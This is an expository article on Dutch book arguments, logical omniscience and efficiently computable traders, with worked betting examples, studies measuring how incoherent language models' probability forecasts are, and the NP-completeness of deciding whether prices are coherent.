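# Efficiently computable traders and the exploitability of incoherent prices

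## What are incoherent prices, and what is a Dutch book?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose the reasoner money however things turn out, even though the reasoner accepts the price of each bet as fair. Philosophers and statisticians use Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. If someone's degrees of belief are also the prices at which they will bet, and those degrees of belief break the laws, another bettor can make a guaranteed profit from them. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937.

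The argument suits coins and elections better than mathematics, where the answer is already fixed and the reasoner lacks only the time to work it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) still uses betting to test prices but limits which bettors count. Prices are defective only if some bettor could make unlimited gains from them at limited risk, using a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (the usual mathematical stand-in for "quickly"). Bettors with such strategies are called efficiently computable traders. This test is weaker than the classical one, in which every possible bettor counts, however much computing the bets would take.

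### Shares and prices

A share of a sentence is a contract worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner, such as a person or a computer program, posts a price between $0 and $1 for the share and promises to buy from or sell to anyone at that price. The price serves as the reasoner's probability for the sentence. For example, someone who posts 50 cents on "the coin will land heads" considers 50 cents a fair price for a one-in-two chance of a dollar.

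A reasoner that buys a share at price *p* gains 1 − *p* if the sentence is true and loses *p* if it is false. If its probability for the sentence is also *p*, its expected gain is *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p*, which is zero. The same holds for a sale. So by its own probabilities, the reasoner has no reason to refuse any single trade.

The Dutch book argument depends on the promise to trade both ways. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, states this as the assumption that the highest price at which someone will buy equals the lowest at which they will sell. Real dealers keep a gap between the two, which gives them a margin of safety that a reasoner with a single price lacks. For example, a dealer who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, on heads and on tails alike, is safe because a bettor who buys both shares pays $1.20 for a certain dollar, and a bettor who sells both receives 80 cents and owes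 a dollar.

Suppose that such a reasoner prices both a sentence A and its negation, not-A, at 60 cents. A bettor sells it one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the bettor pays out $1.00 and keeps 20 cents. The bettor needs no opinion about A, and with a thousand shares of each the profit is $200. If both shares cost 40 cents, the bettor instead buys the pair for 80 cents and collects $1.00. Only prices that add up to exactly $1.00 leave no profit either way. Each trade looks fair by itself because the fault lies in the combination of prices, so exposing it takes bets on both sentences.

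Nobody is sure where the name "Dutch book" comes from. Hájek traces it in print to a 1955 paper by Lehman, who reported it as bookmakers' slang. In a Dutch book argument, the one who posts the odds is the victim, which reverses the roles at a racetrack, where the bookmaker posts them.

### De Finetti's theorem

For a finite list of sentences, a possible world is a consistent way for them to be true or false together. The prices are coherent if there is a probability distribution over the worlds such that the price of each sentence equals the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. For A and not-A there are two worlds, with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, so the coherent prices are *q* and 1 − *q*, and no value of *q* makes both prices 60 cents.

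The theorem is that the prices admit a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent.

Coherent prices do not expose a reasoner to a sure loss. Suppose the reasoner buys *x* shares of a sentence at price *p*, with *x* negative if it sells. Its gain in a given world is *x*(*v* − *p*), where *v* is 1 if the sentence is true there and 0 if not. If we average this gain over all the worlds, using the weights that make the prices coherent, the result is zero, because the average of *v* is *p* by the definition of coherence. The average gain on any collection of bets is therefore also zero, whereas a collection that lost money in every world would have a negative average. Kemeny and Lehman each proved this half in 1955. The Dutch book argument needs it because, as Hájek points out, without it everyone might be open to a sure loss, including those who obey the laws of probability.

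For the other half, suppose first that the list includes every combination of its sentences by "and", "or" and "not". The proof can then take the laws of probability one at a time, as *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (Negri, 2018) does. If a sentence that is certain to be true costs 90 cents, the bettor buys it and collects a dollar. If prices fail to add up, the bettor trades the parts against the whole. Say that in a race with only one winner, "Red wins" costs 30 cents, "Blue wins" costs 40 cents, and "Red or Blue wins" costs 60 cents. The bettor sells the reasoner the two separate shares for 70 cents, buys the combined share for 60, and is 10 cents ahead. After the race the payments cancel. If Red or Blue wins, the bettor owes a dollar on the winner's share and collects a dollar on the combined share. If neither wins, no one owes anything.

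A geometrical picture covers every finite list, complete or not. Treat the prices as a point with one coordinate for each sentence, and treat each world as a point whose coordinates are all 1 or 0. The coherent prices are the weighted averages of the worlds, and together they fill a solid shape with flat sides and with worlds at its corners. For A and not-A this shape is just the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the point (0.6, 0.6) lies off it. Whenever a point lies outside such a shape, a flat surface fits between the two, and the direction at right angles to that surface gives the number of shares to trade in each sentence. In the example, the direction is equal amounts of A and not-A. (A linear program, a standard method of optimisation, can find these numbers.)

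### The demand for logical omniscience

The theorem depends on which worlds count as consistent. If A implies B, no consistent world has A true and B false, so under coherent prices B can't cost less than A. If A costs 70 cents and B costs 50, the bettor can sell A, buy B and keep the 20-cent difference. If A is true, B is also true, and the dollar the bettor collects on B covers the dollar owed on A. If A is false, the bettor owes nothing and still collects a dollar if B is true.

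Garrabrant and colleagues apply this rule to a digit of pi. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, it is true as a matter of arithmetic, so A implies B, and B must cost as much as A, which is $1. If B is false, the same reasoning puts not-B at $1 and B at $0. Any price for B between $0 and $1 was therefore incoherent even before anyone had computed the digit.

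A sensible person would instead price each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents, so that the prices add up to a dollar and favour no digit over another. But only one of the ten digits is consistent with arithmetic, and a bettor with a laptop can quickly compute which one, buy that share for 10 cents and collect a dollar. For the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰, no known method would give the answer in any practical length of time. Classically, a Dutch book still exists there because one of the ten shares is certain to pay, even though nobody can tell which one to buy.

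Only a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of what it knows can be sure of posting coherent prices. This is the problem of logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised it by 1950, and in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule about implications only after someone has proved the implication. Hájek accepts the demand for logical omniscience as part of the argument, whose standard of rationality is an ideal "suitable for logically omniscient agents rather than for humans".

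In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as an example of a claim with plenty of evidence but no proof. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, published a proof on 20 November 2026, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. By the classical standard, then, a price of 95 cents on the hypothesis was incoherent in 2016 and had been since 1859, and mathematicians who withheld full confidence because they had no proof were open to a Dutch book the whole time.

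The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a reasoner that has to post a price on a sentence it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. A price of 50 cents reflects the reasoner's evidence but guarantees a Dutch book, while a blind guess of $0 or $1 might be right and avoid one.

Faster computers would not remove the difficulty either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. The problem is worse in arithmetic, where no computer program can post coherent prices on every sentence. Such a program would price every provable sentence at $1 and every refutable one at $0, and no program can separate the two kinds of sentence in this way.

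### Polynomial time, P, NP and coNP

A procedure does exist in a simpler setting, where sentences are built from *n* basic parts with "and", "or" and "not". Such a sentence is a tautology if it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. One can test for this by checking every row of the sentence's truth table, but the table has 2ⁿ rows.

Computer scientists measure a procedure by how its number of steps grows with *n*, the size of the input, which is normally the number of symbols needed to write it down. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of *n*. A procedure that takes *n*² steps runs in polynomial time, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not, because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any such bound.

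| *n* | *n*² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

At the same speed, 10,000 steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second. Better hardware does little to reduce this difference. A computer a thousand times faster would let the *n*² procedure handle inputs about 32 times as long in the same time, but would let the 2ⁿ procedure handle inputs only about ten symbols longer.

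A better method sometimes closes the gap. Testing whether a 100-digit number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root can take around 10⁵⁰ divisions. In 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur found a way to test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some procedure can decide in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the problem of whether a round trip through a list of places exists within a given distance is in NP, because a route within the limit is a certificate. A "no" can be much harder to establish, as a case in Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* shows. In March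 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the data could add up its length. Researchers did not establish that no shorter tour existed until May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have short certificates. One example is deciding whether a sentence is a tautology, since a single row of the truth table in which the sentence is false proves that it isn't one. Nobody knows a kind of certificate for "yes" answers to this problem that is always short. Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP, because the polynomial-time procedure that solves the problem can also check its answers.

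Whether P equals NP is still an open question. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026). A related statement, VP ≠ VNP, was proved in November 2026. It concerns computations that build polynomials using only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that these could be much weaker than ordinary computations, so the result does not carry over to P versus NP. He expects a long wait for P versus NP, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson senses that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

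A reasoner could price and-or-not sentences quickly and coherently by picking one row of the truth table and treating it as the truth, but it would then be certain about every sentence without evidence. A more open-minded reasoner would reserve the price of $1 for tautologies and price everything else lower. If P and NP differ, no reasoner can compute such prices in polynomial time, because checking whether a sentence's price is $1 would then be a fast test for tautologies.

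## Why limit the computing power of the bettor?

The statistician Leonard Savage described the problem of logical omniscience in terms of money in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To obey the theory fully, they must first compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than they could win. Savage thought this wasteful and asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. If the prize is $1 and the computer time costs $5, it is sensible to guess, but every price except $0 and $1 still fails the classical test.

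One can keep the betting test without requiring omniscience by counting more worlds as possible, which makes a sure loss harder to arrange, or by allowing fewer bettors. Most philosophers who worked on the problem added worlds.

### Possibilities the reasoner has not ruled out

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) followed Savage's article in the same journal issue. It replaced logical possibility with "personal possibility". A sentence is personally possible for someone if they do not know that it is false, and Hacking meant "know" in the sense that matters to an examiner. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), quotes Hacking's example of a man who knows *p*, knows that *p* implies *q*, knows the rule that leads from these to *q*, and still does not know *q*, "simply because he has not thought of putting them together". If people automatically knew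 the result of every such step, anyone who knew the axioms of logic would know all the theorems and so be logically omniscient.

The laws of probability keep their form under this change. No price can be below zero. A sentence must cost $1 if it is not personally possible for it to be false, and the price of "A or B" must equal the price of A plus the price of B if it is not personally possible for both to be true. Each sentence has its own price because a reasoner can know a fact in one wording and miss it in a logically equivalent one.

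In the earlier case, A implies B, A costs 70 cents and B costs 50, so a bettor who sells A and buys B is sure of 20 cents. A reasoner that has not noticed the implication still considers it possible that A is true and B is false. In that case the bettor owes a dollar on A, collects nothing on B and ends up 80 cents behind. The reasoner therefore does not lose in every case it considers possible, and its prices pass the test. Once it notices the implication, it rules out that case and the same prices fail. It must then lower the price of A or raise the price of B until B costs at least as much as A.

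Pettigrew's (2020) *Logical ignorance and logical learning* develops Hacking's idea into a fuller theory called personal probabilism. It defines possibility without using the concept of knowledge. A world is personally possible for someone if nothing they have observed or worked out has ruled it out. De Finetti's theorem still applies, so prices avoid a sure loss across the personally possible worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of those worlds. Geometrically, the acceptable prices fill a solid shape, which extra worlds can only enlarge and discoveries can only shrink.

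Pettigrew illustrates this with three sentences, A, B and C. C is "A or B", but the reasoner has not yet looked at its form. The table applies his example to the horse race from the previous section, with "Red wins" priced at 30 cents, "Blue wins" at 40 and "Red or Blue wins" at 60.

| What the reasoner has noticed so far | Open worlds | What the prices must satisfy | 30, 40 and 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
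| Nothing | 8 | No condition | Pass |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | C costs at least as much as either A or B, and no more than both together | Pass |
| Also, A and B cannot both be true | 3 | C costs exactly as much as A and B together | Fail |

A reasoner at the middle stage has not ruled out a dead heat. In a dead heat, the bettor who sold the separate shares and bought the combined one would owe two dollars, collect one and lose 90 cents overall.

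Pettigrew also shows how a discovery should change prices. Suppose a reasoner at the middle stage gives A a probability of 1/4, B 2/3 and C 3/4. These probabilities put a weight of 2/12 on both A and B being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. If the reasoner then works out that A and B cannot both be true, it deletes the 2/12 and scales up the other weights until they add up to one. The new prices are 10 cents for A, 60 for B and 70 for C. A reasoner that plans to revise its prices in some other way is open to a Dutch book, with some of the bets placed before the discovery and the rest after it.

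### Which logical facts may a reasoner miss?

Daniel Garber reached the same problem from the history of science in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), which responds to a puzzle raised by Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The oddity already had a probability of 1, so it could not raise the probability of anything. Garber's explanation was that Einstein had learned that the theory implied the oddity, which he would already have known if he were logically omniscient.

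Garber therefore treats "T implies E" as a sentence without inner structure, like "it is raining", which is true in some worlds and false in others. A world is any assignment of true or false to the unanalysed sentences that matter to the problem. Garber also gives "implies" some of its usual meaning by requiring that no weight fall on a world where T and "T implies E" are true but E is false.

Suppose a reasoner is certain of E but unsure whether T is true and whether T implies E. It puts 20% on T being true and implying E, 20% on T being true without implying E, 10% on T being false and implying E, and 50% on T being false without implying E. The price of T is therefore 40 cents. When the reasoner discovers that T implies E, only the first and third cases remain, and the price of T rises to about 67 cents.

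Garber considered tying coherence to what a person knows, as Hacking had done, but decided against it. He thought too little of the mathematics of probability would survive, and he did not want to build a notion as disputed as knowledge into the theory. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence.

Eells objected that Garber asked too much of the reasoner in one way and too little in another. Garber's reasoner must price every and-or-not tautology at $1, however long it is, but may put any price on "everything that is F is F", which has no and-or-not structure and so counts as unanalysed. A richer logic would not help, because it too would contain extremely complicated truths and leave out some trivial ones. No polynomial-time test for tautologies is known, which supports Eells's claim that Garber asked too much.

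Eells thought Hacking asked too little of the reasoner. Hacking had revised the Dutch book argument to admit only bettors who know no more than the reasoner. Such a bettor cannot exploit an incoherence that the reasoner has not noticed. The argument then requires only that reasoners not know they are incoherent, so the standard each must meet depends on what that reasoner has noticed. Eells suggested that the line between the logical facts a reasoner must know and those it may miss should depend on how complex the facts are, or else that rationality comes in degrees, depending on where a person's line falls. He left it to others to find a suitable measure of complexity.

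### Can a reasoner fail Hacking's test?

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, doubts that a test of this kind forbids anything. He was criticizing a theory by Robbie Williams that resembles Pettigrew's. A logic student might follow a proof and be certain of all its premises but still doubt the conclusion. She can say that, for her, the conclusion might be false. A world in which it is false then remains possible for her, so the test permits her doubt. Dogramaci thinks any apparent violation can be excused in this way, by adding another world to those that count as possible for the person.

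Pettigrew replies that ruling out worlds and setting probabilities are separate processes, and that one can go wrong without the other. He has taught and proved many times that if *p* implies *q*, then not-*q* implies not-*p*, so he has ruled out every world in which this fails. If some lapse left him only 50% sure of it, he would violate his own norm. That seems right, provided there is a fact about which worlds he has ruled out, independent of what he later believes. But Pettigrew leaves open how thinking rules out a world, and someone who sees only a person's prices cannot tell whether that person has had a lapse or has not yet ruled out the relevant worlds.

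The old problem might also return, because a sentence could be true in every open world without the reasoner realising it. Pettigrew says this cannot happen, since the reasoner has to rule out worlds itself. This is less clear when the reasoner rules them out in stages. On Monday, someone might rule out the worlds where X is false and Y is true, then on Tuesday rule out those where both are false, and never notice that X is true in all the remaining worlds.

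Dogramaci prefers to return to knowledge, but he bases the requirement on what a person is in a position to know, so that people can't escape it by refusing to believe things. A person is in a position to know what follows by one simple step of reasoning, but not Fermat's Last Theorem, unless they have a proof. Since a chain of simple steps can lead to any theorem of elementary logic, Dogramaci also limits the requirement to questions that the person considers or ought to consider. He does not define "simple", so the measure that Eells wanted is still missing.

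Some reasoners could work something out but don't bother. Pettigrew uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information, as Hacking had already suggested, to argue that they should think a question through whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. In Savage's case, suppose a person wins a dollar for naming the digit correctly and considers all ten values equally likely. A guess is worth 10 cents on average. Computing the digit first makes the bet worth a dollar, so the computation is worth 90 cents. The person should compute if it costs 50 cents and guess if it costs $5. The same reasoning explains why a reasoner that could compute anything instantly and at no cost ought to know every logical truth, although it might still have good reason not to find out empirical facts, such as the number of books in a library.

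This is a good answer to Savage, but the 90 cents comes from the person's own probabilities. Someone who is sure there is no pattern expects to gain nothing by looking, so the rule gives them no reason to look.

### A pattern that the reasoner never notices

The efficient-trader test, by contrast, takes no account of what the reasoner has noticed. A simple pattern in arithmetic shows the difference.

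Suppose that on day *n* a reasoner posts a price on the sentence "7ⁿ ends in 1". The last digits of the powers of 7 run 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat, so the sentence is true on every fourth day. The reasoner never detects this cycle and posts 25 cents every day, because about a quarter of the past sentences were true. A slow program computes each power in full and outputs the answer ten days later. The reasoner then corrects that sentence's price to $1 if it is true or $0 if it is false.

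The reasoner could go on like this for a million days and still meet Hacking's standard. At any moment it is waiting for answers to the latest few sentences and has ruled out no combination of answers, and prices of 25 cents apiece are a weighted average of those combinations.

A bettor who knows the cycle can buy one share on every twelfth day. Twelve is a multiple of four, so every share pays a dollar, and each answer arrives before the next purchase. The bettor risks 25 cents on the first share and is never behind after it pays. Each purchase earns 75 cents, so the first hundred earn $75, and the total grows without limit. The bettor only has to compute whether 12 divides the number of the day, so the reasoner fails the efficient-trader test.

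Suppose instead that the reasoner has noticed the cycle before day 12 but carelessly posts 25 cents that day anyway, and gets every other price right. The day 12 price fails Hacking's test, because the sentence is true in every world the reasoner considers possible, so a buyer is sure to make 75 cents a share. But the same prices pass the efficient-trader test. Each bettor's order for a single day is finite, so day 12 offers only a finite profit, and later days add none. The prices would still pass if the reasoner made the same mistake for a thousand days.

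### Slow proofs and fast bettors

Limiting the bettor's computing power would achieve little if a single win counted as exploiting the prices. Ten bettors who each buy a different value of Savage's digit at 10 cents need no computing, and one of them is certain to make 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring the bettor to make unlimited gains at limited risk. A finite program can store only finitely many lucky answers, so it needs a method to keep winning after those run out.

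They also keep a version of Hacking's possibilities. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit both Hacking and Eells with calling for a weaker Dutch book test. They object that earlier proposals relax the rule about implications until a proof arrives but don't specify what the prices should be in the meantime. In the powers of 7 example, the reasoner makes all its mistakes during that interval.

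The possibilities come from a deductive process, a computable procedure such as a theorem prover that keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The list is always finite, and the process can be arbitrarily slow. On a given day, a plausible world is an assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence proved so far true. These worlds are much like Garber's, except that their number shrinks as proofs arrive and they don't depend on what the reasoner notices.

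The plausible worlds determine what a bettor's holdings are worth. A share of an unsettled sentence pays a dollar in some of them and nothing in others, so the bettor cannot count the share as a win until the deductive process proves the sentence. In the example, the slow multiplying program is the deductive process, and the bettor waits for it between purchases.

Each day *n*, traders must work out their orders in time polynomial in *n*, but the deductive process has no such limit. A trader can therefore use a pattern long before the process has proved the individual sentences that fit it, and a reasoner that ignores the pattern forever can lose an unlimited amount to that trader.

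This largely answers Eells's objections. Every and-or-not tautology is true in all plausible worlds from the first day, so a trader that buys one below $1 makes a sure profit. But the reasoner fails the test only if some trader can keep finding such bargains within the time limit, so underpricing hard tautologies does not by itself count against the reasoner. The reasoner also cannot avoid failing by not looking, as it could under Hacking's test, because the standard is what the traders can compute.

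Eells, however, wanted to separate the logical facts that a reasoner must recognise from those it may miss, and the efficient-trader test does not require a reasoner to recognise any particular fact by any particular day. A reasoner that priced "everything that is F is F" at 50 cents for its first thousand days could still pass. The test also leaves out the comparison that troubled Savage, between the effort a computation takes and the size of the prize, because the limit on a trader's computing time is the same whether a dollar or a million is at stake.

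## How much guaranteed profit do incoherent prices offer, and how hard is it to find?

A bettor can make a sure profit if A and not-A are both priced at 60 cents, or both at 50.1 cents. De Finetti's theorem classifies both pairs of prices as incoherent, although the 50.1-cent prices are each only a tenth of a cent from being coherent. A finer measure of incoherence is the amount that a bettor is sure to win. This measure requires a limit on the size of the bets, because doubling every bet doubles the profit.

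### The largest guaranteed profit

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the bettor to one share in total, divided in any way among purchases and sales. It defines the arbitrage profit as the most the bettor can then be sure of winning. If A and not-A are priced at 60 cents each, the best plan is to sell half a share of each. The bettor receives 60 cents, pays out 50 whichever sentence is true, and keeps 10. At 50.1 cents each, the same plan earns a tenth of a cent.

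For a longer list of prices *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, a linear program finds the best plan. Let *b*ᵢ be the number of shares of sentence *i* that the bettor buys, with a negative number for a sale, and let *t* be the guaranteed profit. The task is to make *t* as large as possible under these conditions:

- in every world, *b*₁(*v*₁ − *p*₁) + … + *b*ₙ(*v*ₙ − *p*ₙ) is at least *t*, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is true in that world and 0 if not;
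- |*b*₁| + … + |*b*ₙ| is at most 1.

The profit condition must hold in every world, so the program has one constraint for each world. The prices are coherent exactly when the largest possible *t* is zero.

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the prices are from coherent ones. For any coherent list *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, some set of weights on the worlds makes each *c*ᵢ the average of *v*ᵢ, so the bettor's average profit under those weights is *b*₁(*c*₁ − *p*₁) + … + *b*ₙ(*c*ₙ − *p*ₙ). With at most one share in total, this average can't be more than the largest gap between a *c*ᵢ and its *p*ᵢ. A guaranteed profit can't be more than the average profit, so it can't be more than that gap either. This holds for every coherent list, including the one nearest to the prices.

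By the minimax theorem from game theory, the best plan reaches this bound, so the arbitrage profit equals the largest single error relative to the nearest coherent prices. In linear programming terms, finding the nearest coherent prices is the dual of finding the best bets. If A and not-A are each priced at 60 cents, the nearest coherent prices are 50 cents each, so both prices are off by 10 cents.

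Andrews and Sarkar give an example in which an AI language model forecast a stock's return for the next day. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of at most one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to the return landing in either range. Suppose these are the dollar prices of shares that each pay $1 if their event happens. The prices of the two parts add up to only 0.7833, so the combined share costs 3.34 cents too much. A bettor can buy a third of a share in each part for a total of 26.11 cents and sell a third of a combined share for 27.22 cents. The payoffs cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps about 1.11 cents. The dual problem gives the same figure, since the three prices agree if the price of each part rises by 1.11 cents and the combined price falls by 1.11 cents.

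### How incoherent are language models?

This example comes from a test of 15 language models, ranging from Mistral Small 3.2 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular trading date in the second half of 2025. They gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability that the return would fall in a given set of one, two or three ranges. There are 14 such sets, and they asked about each in a separate session, as unconnected users would. Of the study's 365,100 queries, 345,500 went to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, which early trials had suggested was unusually coherent.

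Of the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B gave answers that allowed the lowest mean arbitrage profit, about 0.2 cents per share. The profit was at least 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1 cent on 6. Rounding can't explain profits this large, since rounding answers to four decimal places can create a profit of at most 0.005 cents. Mistral Small 3.2's answers allowed the highest mean profit, 19.9 cents. By the dual, making its answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average.

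The models differed much less in accuracy. Their mean Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But forecasts can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, as when a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

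Nobody could trade at these probabilities, so the profits are only a measure of incoherence. The measure also depends on the list of questions, because adding questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. Adding 16 questions about the joint behaviour of two stocks raised the mean profit by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's average profit in the main test. Among lists of equal length, incoherence was still greater where the events had closer logical connections, which suggests that the increase wasn't just an effect of longer lists.

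GPT-OSS-120B also became less coherent when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and much less coherent when they offered an uninformed guess of 70%. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only slightly, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. But putting all 14 questions in a single query cut the incoherence to about the level of rounding error. The model could evidently make its answers consistent when it had all the questions at once, and most of the incoherence arose between answers it gave separately.

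Other evidence suggests that extra computation helps too. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested language models with Dutch books and with tasks in which evidence arrives step by step. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. They did far better with modern reasoning abilities and the ability to run code, coming close to the correct probabilities even in problems with no exact formula.

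### Bets before and after a revision

The linear program covers prices that a reasoner posts at one moment, but a reasoner's prices today can also clash with the prices it expects to post later. Suppose it prices "it will rain on Sunday" at 60 cents. It also thinks that tomorrow's weather forecast is equally likely to move this price to 80 cents or to 20, which makes 50 cents on average. A bettor can then make three trades at prices the reasoner considers fair:

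1. Today, the bettor sells the reasoner a rain share for 60 cents.
2. Also today, the bettor pays the reasoner 50 cents for a promise to hand over, tomorrow, whatever a rain share then costs.
3. Tomorrow, the bettor collects on the promise and uses the money to buy a rain share from the reasoner.

On Sunday the two rain shares cancel, and the bettor is 10 cents ahead whatever the forecast and the weather.

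*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a reasoner's wealth such bets can take. It limits the bets by requiring that the reasoner always have enough money to cover the most it could owe on the contracts it has sold. Suppose the reasoner starts with $1. After the third trade, it has lost 10 cents for each rain share it has sold and could still owe a dollar on each. The bettor can therefore trade at most 1/1.1 shares, or about 0.91, and takes about 9.1 cents of the reasoner's dollar.

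In general, let *D* be the total variation distance between the reasoner's current probabilities and the average of those it expects to have after the revision. *D* is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any one event, and here it is 0.1. A set of bets can guarantee that the reasoner loses a fraction *D*/(1 + *D*) of its wealth, and Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of bets under the same limit can guarantee a larger loss. Since *D* is at most 1, the guaranteed loss is at most half of the reasoner's wealth.

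Their experiments also count against any general link between coherence and accuracy. They measured incoherence differently, by comparing the average shift in a model's predictions with how much the predictions vary from one update to another. On seven of eight datasets, one or the other of the two versions of TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, had the lowest prediction error. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a standard approximation to Bayesian updating that was generally less accurate. The high correlation that Andrews and Sarkar found may be specific to language models, or to forecasts of stock returns.

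### A row for every world

Computers can solve a linear program in time polynomial in its size, so the time needed to find the best bets depends mostly on the number of rows. The stock questions take little time because the 14 events distinguish only four worlds, one for each range of returns. Even four days of returns give only 4⁴ = 256 worlds. But *n* independent sentences give 2ⁿ worlds, one for each row of their truth table.

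Checking the prices a few at a time does not always avoid this, as an example in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) shows. A doctor believes that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, but finds each gene in only 60% of patients. The matching prices are $1 each for "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", and 60 cents each for A, B and C. A bettor buys the three single-gene shares for $1.80, sells the three "or" shares for $3.00, and so starts with $1.20.

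| Genes present | Bettor collects | Bettor owes | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $1.20 |
| One | $1 | $2 | $0.20 |
| Two | $2 | $3 | $0.20 |
| Three | $3 | $3 | $1.20 |

The bettor is guaranteed a profit of at least 20 cents on six shares, or about 3.3 cents per share. Any five of the six prices are coherent, so checking every group of five would not reveal the incoherence.

### Why deciding coherence is NP-complete

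Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a list of prices for and-or-not sentences is coherent, without calculating how much profit the prices offer. According to Finger, George Boole first proposed it, and several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson brought it to the attention of AI researchers in 1986. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that it is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and none exists if P and NP differ.

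The problem is in NP because coherent prices have a short certificate. The certificate is a set of weights on the worlds that produces the prices, and a list of *m* prices never needs weight on more than *m* + 1 worlds, even though there could be 2ⁿ worlds. The weights have to satisfy *m* + 1 equations, one for each price and one that makes the weights add up to 1. If more than *m* + 1 worlds carry weight, there are more weights than equations, so one can shift weight among the worlds without changing any price or the total until one of the weights reaches zero. Repeating this step leaves at most *m* + 1 worlds. For a hundred sentences, 101 worlds are enough, and a computer can quickly check that their weights give the right prices.

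Testing whether prices are coherent is at least as hard as any other problem in NP because it includes satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some world makes every sentence on a list true. If every sentence on the list is priced at $1, the prices are coherent exactly when such a world exists, so a fast test for coherence would also be a fast test for satisfiability.

Prices can also make an easy problem hard. Satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time when each sentence is an "or" of at most two parts, such as "not A or not B". Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that deciding coherence is NP-complete even for sentences this simple. Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match.

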